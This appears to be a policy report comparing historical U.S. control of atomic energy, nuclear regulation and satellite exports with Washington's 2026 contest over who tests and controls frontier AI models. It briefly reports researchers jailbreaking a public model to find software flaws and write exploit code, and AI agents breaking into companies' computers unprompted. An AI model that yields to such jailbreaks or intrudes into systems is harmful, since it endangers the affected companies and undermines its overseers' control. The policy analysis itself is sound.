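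In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, Groves thought the bill was too weak on security. He also wanted the military to keep custody of the weapons. Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners, then replaced the Army as the owner of atomic energy. The AEC received the Army's plants and laboratories as well as legal power, whereas Homeland Security later received the medical stockpile without the people who ran it.

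### Secret from the moment it exists

McMahon's first draft would have let scientists share basic research and restricted only the related technical information. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that Congress could not find a workable way to separate the two. Early in 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying also made members more cautious. The final act controlled nearly all atomic information, and its heavy punishments for spreading secrets were a last-minute change, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

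The act controlled "restricted data," which it defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born classified," meaning that it is secret as soon as someone discovers it and officials decide only whether to release it. The rule covers people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist who worked out a restricted fact at home could break the law by telling a colleague.

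The government has usually enforced the rule by asking people to comply. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the AEC's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges after a similar request. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb and refused to comply. The government won a temporary court order against it but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist found no other lawsuit of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable."

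The commission remained secretive under civilian control, partly because its main work was still making bombs. Civilian scientists had also helped create the habit of secrecy. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, physicists began withholding their own papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and spent the war trying to use heavy water, but never had enough of it. When a civilian research council began working with the military, it gave each scientist only the information needed for one task. Quist thinks it did so to convince officers that academics could keep secrets. A civilian AI tester that depended on the NSA for classified information could feel the same pressure to prove it could keep secrets.

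### Promoter and regulator

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build reactors and made it easier to declassify information. It also left the AEC to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Walker (2000) argues in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* that these duties were often incompatible. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill off the benefits of atomic energy.

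The conflict became public the next year. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. Another commissioner told Congress about the panel's doubts, and the AEC refused to give the panel's report to Michigan's governor.

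On August 2 the commission voted three to one to approve construction, provided that the company settled the safety questions before operating the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

Congress responded to the dispute by establishing the safety panel in law and making its reports on license applications public. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, also considered moving regulation to a separate agency. They advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. A proposal for a separate frontier AI regulator would face the same objection.

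The AEC later had a more serious reason to hide a result. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core that was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected more, steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the new water ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, the agency was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking President Nixon's support for another advanced reactor.

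Walker, who wrote as the official historian of the AEC's successor, credits the AEC's staff with demanding high safety standards over the industry's protests. But an agency that runs the tests, licenses the product and needs the public to like it has good reasons to keep quiet about a bad result.

### Why Congress split the commission

The split followed the AEC's loss of public trust in a series of disputes over radiation limits, waste heat and nuclear waste. No accident caused it. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that year, told the industry to expect a referee, not an ally, but he had limited success winning over the AEC's critics.

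The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 gave the industry's supporters a reason to want change too. Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably faster, while critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote the industry. Both groups supported the split, according to the NRC. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974.

In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator created by Congress, took over licensing and safety. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) explains that a separate research agency took over atomic development and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The research agency, rather than the NRC, inherited the power to declassify restricted atomic data.

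### What did Three Mile Island change?

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped.

Although President Carter left nuclear safety with the NRC, the accident changed how the agency worked. The NRC paused operating licenses until February 1980. It tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site. It also opened an office to study problems at working reactors, because similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and nobody had passed on the warning. The Federal Emergency Management Agency began helping to evaluate evacuation plans.

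The nuclear industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Carter's investigating commission had recommended that companies "set and police" their own standards in addition to meeting the government's. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months but had no legal authority, so it relied on pressure from other companies. It did not publish its findings.

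That secrecy affected what the NRC told the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the companies privately. GAO told the NRC to publish such notices anyway. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

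Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but that is weak evidence that INPO works, because the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Nieh has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. But by April 2026, only one of nine companies in an Energy Department program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers.

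The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations depends on utilities believing that one accident could ruin them all. Frontier AI companies might believe that too, but they compete hard for customers and guard their methods from one another. Most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

### Satellites move to the State Department

Until the early 1990s the State Department licensed exports of communications satellites as if they were weapons. No other country treated them that way, according to SpaceNews. In 1992 State handed licensing for about half of them to Commerce, and in March 1996 President Clinton ordered it to transfer the rest. As a safeguard, Commerce sent every application to four other agencies, including State and the Pentagon, and all five voted on the conditions, according to The Space Review.

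Chinese rockets exploded in January 1995 and February 1996, destroying satellites built by two American companies, Hughes and Loral. After the second explosion, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause. Loral formed a committee that included Hughes, met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, and produced more than 200 pages of data and analysis. China's space rockets were closely related to its long-range missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable might also help improve the missiles.

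Loral admitted that its committee gave the Chinese a report before consulting the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The company said the fault was a defective solder joint and no significant technology was transferred. At least three classified studies reportedly concluded that the episode had harmed national security. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million.

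The affair became a political scandal in April 1998, when *The New York Times* reported a criminal investigation. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. In October, Congress used the annual defense bill to return control over satellite exports to the State Department, as Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* reports. The change took effect on March 15, 1999.

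Loral's case was a poor argument for the transfer, because State was the department it had failed to consult. Hughes's case gave critics a better argument, because a Commerce official had cleared the company's 1995 report to the Chinese. Congress had now written the arrangement into law, so no president could undo it alone.

### How much business did the transfer cost?

American companies built an average of 83 percent of the world's commercial satellites before 1999 and about 50 percent afterwards, according to The Space Review. The French manufacturer Alcatel's share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004. An industry association campaigning for looser rules estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012).

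These figures don't show how much of the loss the rules caused. Via Satellite (2000) pointed out that worldwide revenue from building satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so American companies would have had a hard year anyway. The size of the loss also depends on which satellites the analyst counts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the American share of all commercial communications satellites had fallen 20 percent since 1999, but the share of those in high, fixed orbits had fallen only 10 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from the large low-orbit networks that American companies built in the late 1990s, which made their earlier share of all satellites unusually high.

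The laboratory's report gives the best evidence of how the rules did damage. The laboratory and Commerce surveyed 202 space companies and business units. The government had denied less than 1 percent of their weapons-export applications from 2003 to 2006, but the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because approval took so long. Permission to give technical help to a foreign customer took more than three months on average. European competitors advertised their products as free of American rules. The companies had an interest in blaming regulation, and the report also found that the industry was generally healthy. Still, a buyer with a launch date has good reason to avoid a supplier that must wait months for permission to discuss the design.

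The security benefit is even harder to measure. Chinese operators switched from satellites covered by American rules to European ones, so they still got satellites, though the policy may have denied them American engineers' advice.

In April 2012 the Defense and State departments sent Congress a study of the risks of loosening satellite export rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. A defense law enacted in January 2013 allowed the president to return control of most commercial satellite exports to Commerce, and the departments made the change in 2014. Congress kept the ban on exporting commercial satellites to China.

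### What decided the outcome?

In 1945 the Army had the authority, the experts and the secrets of the atomic program, but it lost them to a commission created later. This is strong evidence against the prediction that existing legal power keeps an agency in charge.

Staffing had more effect on how well a new owner did the job than on which agency got it. The AEC inherited the Army's laboratories, and the NRC began with people who had been regulating reactors for years. State won control of satellites but was slow to process applications, and the Air Force laboratory recommended checking whether State had enough staff.

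The way officials described the technology best explains the satellite case. Satellites changed little between 1996 and 2013, but Congress began treating them as weapons and then went back to treating them as ordinary products for most customers. In 1946, Congress thought of atomic energy mainly as a weapon. That doesn't explain why civilians won control of it, but it helps explain why they had to keep so many secrets.

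Agencies that were blamed did not always lose their authority. The AEC lost its regulatory work because of years of criticism, but the NRC kept that work after a much worse accident. Presidents also had mixed success in getting the arrangement they wanted. Nixon got a separate licensing agency, while Clinton signed a defense bill that reversed his own decision on satellites. Truman's case is weak evidence because he abandoned the May-Johnson bill before Congress chose.

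The committees largely behaved as predicted. The 1946 act created the Joint Committee and gave it oversight of the whole subject, and the committee's staff later advised against splitting the AEC. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, less than three years after voting for the split. Both satellite laws were part of defense bills, which the armed services committees write.

### How similar is frontier AI?

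| Technology | Who owned it | How many firms held it | What the government could count or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy in 1946 | The federal government | None independently | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that made them |
| Nuclear power after 1954 | Private utilities, though the government at first owned the fuel | A few reactor manufacturers and a growing number of utilities | Every licensed reactor and its fuel |
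| Commercial satellites in 1999 | Private companies | A few American manufacturers and their foreign rivals | The satellites and launches, but not every conversation between engineers |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Private companies | A few leading American developers and their foreign rivals | Data centers and chips, but not every copy of a model |

Atomic energy in 1946 is the weakest comparison because the government already owned the technology, so Congress only had to choose which officials would run it. To own frontier AI in the same way, the government would have to buy or seize it from companies that have their own staff and customers.

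Satellites are a closer comparison to AI, because private companies built them for a world market and could lose business to foreign rivals. The dispute was also largely about knowledge, which is harder to control than hardware. If a defense agency took over AI export licensing and approved licenses slowly, American developers could lose customers abroad even if the agency almost never refused one. But the satellite case offers little guidance on AI safety within the United States, because licensing officials were deciding who could receive a satellite, not whether it might malfunction.

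Nuclear power after 1954 is the most useful comparison for safety. Private companies ran a technology that could harm people who had not agreed to the risk, and their regulator had to judge it before anyone had much experience with it. AI is harder to inspect, because a reactor stays in one place and has valves an inspector can check, while a developer can change a model without moving any equipment and someone who steals a copy can run it where no inspector will see it.

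## Who gained control of frontier AI in Washington during 2026?

Unlike the atomic program in 1946, frontier AI was privately owned in 2026, so officials in Washington fought over who would test models and who could decide when to release them. The Commerce Department, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the president's staff each gained something between April and December. CAISI, the government's most experienced civilian tester, lost two directors and then lost direct management of some senior staff.

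### The Mythos alarm

The contest began in April with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public over safety concerns but let selected organizations use for security testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws unknown to software makers, in every major operating system and web browser.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to gain influence. His department doesn't test AI models, but he worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to him. His warnings helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted in March, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By April 17 Wiles was planning to meet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of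 staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, might have expected to lead the response. But *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system, and that the two disagreed about where their jobs overlapped.

CAISI lost its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, even though a scare about what a model could do might also have been expected to strengthen the agency. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still being hired. Transformer said the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, gave his past work at Anthropic as the reason. If that is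 right, CAISI lost a director for having worked at one of the few companies where people learn to test such models. His replacement, Chris Fall, ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term.

Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage CAISI with him. This account comes from a senior Commerce official, by way of The Information and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If it is accurate, Commerce had offered to share the center months before the White House took over some of its officials.

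### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that days later, CAISI staff were ordered without explanation to take the announcement off the web. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to say on the record whether the testing program was continuing.

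The page came down during a dispute over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. A source told Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku that Commerce officials and national security aides were in a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The Next Web reported that Cairncross's office had proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House cyber office was also drafting rules under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

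Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. The companies were less wary of the military than that suggests. In May the Pentagon announced that eight of them had agreed to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that sells the Pentagon a finished model may still not want an intelligence agency to search an unreleased one for weaknesses, because the NSA sometimes keeps the flaws it finds for its own use.

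A third group in the administration wanted as little government testing as possible. Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quickly played down Kevin Hassett's proposal to approve AI models the way the government approves drugs. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs."

### The order Trump canceled and then signed

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 in front of the leaders of five AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning, without telling other officials, and passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything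 to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump's own side was divided. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, which went much further than the draft.

Trump signed an order on June 2 that Lawfare described as nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. The main known change was to how long the government could spend with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed a window of 90 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Sacks's call seems to have shortened the industry's wait, but it did not change which agencies were in charge.

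The Next Web reported that the canceled order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to report on their most powerful models. But Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the leaked text as voluntary throughout, so the report may refer to an earlier version.

Executive Order 14409 does not name CAISI or the Director of National Intelligence. The White House divided the main civilian and frontier model tasks as follows.

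| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting civilian federal computers | Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House budget office, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director |
| Running a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |
| Designing the classified cyber test and the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA | The White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and Commerce, through NIST |
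| Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others at the Pentagon |

Commerce appears only in the third row, although its CAISI had been testing frontier models for almost two years. The NSA director can decide that a model is covered without asking Commerce. The intelligence agencies did not get their new center, but the NSA got this decision, which is the most important one. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that Bessent's personal influence might explain why Treasury got the clearinghouse.

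The order set a 60-day deadline for the test and the framework. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said it showed that the administration had little appetite for regulating AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told one AI company that it needed a license.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak." They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief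 executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Bessent.

Roughly a day of hurried discussion followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. The company now needed a license to let any foreign person use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

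The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government also reportedly had no plan to restrict rival models with similar abilities. The danger was probably smaller than Sacks suggested, although the technical details were still unclear more than a month later.

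CAISI played only a minor part in the decision. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested the model days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Commerce had asked other agencies to review satellite exports in the 1990s, but it did not seek a formal review this time. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require one.

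### Was using Fable an export?

Export rules let the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Commerce had used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control who could use an AI model.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, while the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter also did not explain what military intelligence use the models would serve.

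A more basic problem is that using Fable may not be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users send questions and receive answers, while the model's code and weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

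Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. But the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein was less dismissive of the government's case. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might be covered. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. He also pointed out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

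On June 23 Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled.

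### Getting the models back

Lutnick ended the first week in a stronger position. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. Earlier in the year, colleagues had complained that he lacked a firm grasp of his own department's jurisdiction. Now he was leading AI access talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit and standing next to Trump at a press conference.

He had signed the letter, but others had at least as much say in what happened next. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, an economic aide close to Sacks, argued for what the industry wanted. Duncan (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick on June 18 whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

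On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted all controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI had stopped publishing assessments by then, so the public had only Anthropic's account of the results.

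Lutnick's letter concerned foreign nationals, but the known fix addressed a jailbreak, and foreign nationals regained access to Fable along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Commerce probably cited nationality because it needed a legal basis to act, not because foreign access was the danger officials were trying to prevent.

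Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the tests, and supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer refuse such access, but Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days and had less reason to feel free to refuse. During the same period, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. No published rule required either company to do these things, and a smaller developer would have had trouble finding out what the government expected.

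### CAISI loses another director

Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July after less than three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became CAISI's acting director and still held both jobs in November. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. A loan from a government technology fund raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

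CAISI's supporters in Congress had trouble finding out who was in charge. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, defended CAISI's research in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), which he copied to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, as well as to Wiles and the director of the NSA. In August, a group of senators asked which agencies and officials decided whether a company could develop, release or export a model. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) listed seven possible offices and "other relevant agencies."

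### Self-policing after the break-ins

In July, AI agents began breaking into real companies' computers without anyone telling them to, starting with Hugging Face. The administration's main public response came on September 29, when Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary safety accord. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. By early November, the White House had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

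The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," which explains CAISI's latest name. The White House announced the change in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Ruberry lists Vance, Bessent, Sacks and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is also a member, and the group reports to Trump and Wiles.

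In May the intelligence director's office failed to get a testing center, but five months later its new head, Clayton, was leading the government's AI policy. He was still awaiting Senate confirmation in mid-July, so he was not yet director when the office sought the center. His appointment may reflect the president's confidence in him more than any success by the intelligence agencies. The task force gave him a say in policy but no laboratory and no new power over companies.

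CAISI had specialists, and on October 12 Reuters relayed a report that the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which CAISI officials would report informally to a White House office while the center stayed in Commerce.

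Critics fear that political aides will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think a small office might get more attention and money by working near the president. The second argument is easy to understand after June, because CAISI's formal independence had given it little influence over the decision on Anthropic. But being closer to the White House helps the public only if someone there wants to hear bad news about a model, and the April dispute over Burns gives some reason to doubt that anyone does.

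In early December, the Super Intelligence Force had about two months left to finish its report. Trump had also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Sacks, whose phone call stopped the May signing, co-chaired that council in the spring and also sits on the task force.

### A stronger reaction to the smaller harm

The government reacted more forcefully to the event that did less harm. It took Fable offline within three days of the model's release after Amazon's researchers showed that it could help find software flaws, although there was no public report of an attacker using their method. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, but more than two months later the public response was a promise of self-policing and a committee.

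This was partly because the government had a tool for only one of these problems. Commerce could at least argue that export law applied to foreigners using a dangerous model, but a license requirement would not have stopped a model from leaving its test environment without permission. Executive Order 14409 had the same limit, because the NSA's classified test measures a model's cyber capabilities, not whether it will act in ways its developer didn't intend.

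Politics may also partly explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But hostility to Anthropic can't explain all of the administration's concern about capable models, since the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

The June shutdown may also have made officials want a gentler response to the next incident. It had brought a lawsuit and complaints from both parties in Congress, and it had interrupted service for customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. These explanations overlap, and two episodes are too few to separate them.

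### How the six factors performed

Legal power explains who acted first better than it explains who kept control. Commerce led the June response because it could issue a binding order in a day, even though the order Trump had just signed gave it only a minor role. But by October the president had put other officials in charge of AI policy, and the White House was taking over some of Commerce's own specialists.

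In the spring, the worry was hacking, and that description of the harm helped the NSA. In June, Commerce's legal power seems to have shaped how the harm was described. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, but the letter was about foreigners because that was what Commerce's power covered. A department that uses an old law to respond to an incident may describe the incident in whatever terms the law requires.

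CAISI's expert staff did not give it control of frontier AI. But the White House wanted those experts nearby, so when someone else has the authority, having the right people may only make an office worth taking over.

Blame does not clearly explain who gained control. The White House official who complained about coordination with Commerce was in effect blaming the department for the transfer. But Cairncross, whom Bessent's allies had criticized since the spring for moving too slowly, was one of the two officials due to receive CAISI's staff.

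On May 21, before the order was final, Trump said he did not want rules that slowed American companies, so his remarks are a fair test of his influence. He got a voluntary order with a shorter waiting period. Three weeks after he spoke, Commerce Secretary Lutnick took two leading American models offline. Trump appeared beside Lutnick soon afterward and seems to have accepted the decision. Trump's general view of regulation was a poor guide to what his administration would do about a particular model.

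Congress played too small a part to test the prediction about committees. Its members wrote letters and worked on a bill for CAISI, but the major changes of 2026 came from the president and his officials, who could reorganize CAISI without a new law.

### Did Commerce win?

Commerce was the only department to make a company switch off a frontier model in 2026. That example may matter more to other developers than anything in Executive Order 14409. But Commerce did this only once, to one company and on doubtful legal grounds, and senior officials outside the department helped end the action. The department's testing center, CAISI, had little say in the action, so it gained nothing from Lutnick's victory.

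The NSA has a stronger formal claim. Its director decides which models need special attention, regardless of who currently has influence at the White House. But the arrangement depends on developers agreeing to take part and future presidents leaving the order in place.

The president's own staff gained the most practical control. Wiles helped settle the Anthropic dispute and receives the task force's reports, while Kratsios and Cairncross were set to direct some of the government's best testers. They still do not own frontier AI as an agency would, with a law, a budget and a permanent staff. The White House group is also unusually prone to turnover. By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. Whoever handles the next incident may have to ask former staff how the last one ended.

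## How would each owner test models?

If a frontier model causes harm, whoever takes charge will need to know what the model can do, and much of that knowledge will come from tests done before its release. Each kind of ownership already has a working example. For defense, it is the process in Executive Order 14409, and for commerce, it is CAISI's agreements with developers. The United States has no regulator for frontier AI, so the best example of regulatory ownership is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces on companies that sell advanced models in Europe.

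| Question | Defense (Executive Order 14409) | Commerce (CAISI) | Regulation (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the test cover? | Cyber capability | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, plus safeguards | Any risk of large-scale harm |
| Who sets the pass mark? | The NSA, working with Treasury and CISA | Nobody | The developer, though the Commission can challenge it |
| Who runs the test? | The government | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Mostly the developer, though the Commission can run its own |
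| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes |
| What follows a worrying result? | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | Private feedback to the developer | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

### How the classified test works

The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model." Officials run it against the classified cyber benchmarks, and the NSA director decides whether it exceeds the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government its 30 days of access before releasing the model to "trusted partners," organizations that get early access so they can protect their own systems. The White House order lets the developer and the government choose those partners together. After that, the developer can release the model to the public whenever it likes.

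A model that exceeds the threshold has proved very good at hacking, which also makes it valuable to people defending computers, so the threshold isn't a pass mark in the usual sense. The order sets no second level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it rules out using this process to create a licensing system. An administration that wanted to stop a release would have to rely on another legal power, as Commerce did with export controls.

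The 30-day period also ends before the trusted partners receive the model, rather than before its public release. The order sets no separate period for a developer that releases a model directly to the public.

Officials finished the framework's details by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework on September 10, although only its benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

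The process will apparently skip open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. Open models are still less capable than the best American products, so the exemption may do little harm at first. But testing before release is most useful for open models, because nobody can switch them off once thousands of people have copied them. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on the company's own servers.

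The NSA wants more access than the order requires companies to give. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Without those names, outsiders can't tell whether the test covers most frontier models or only a few.

### Should one agency set and apply the standard?

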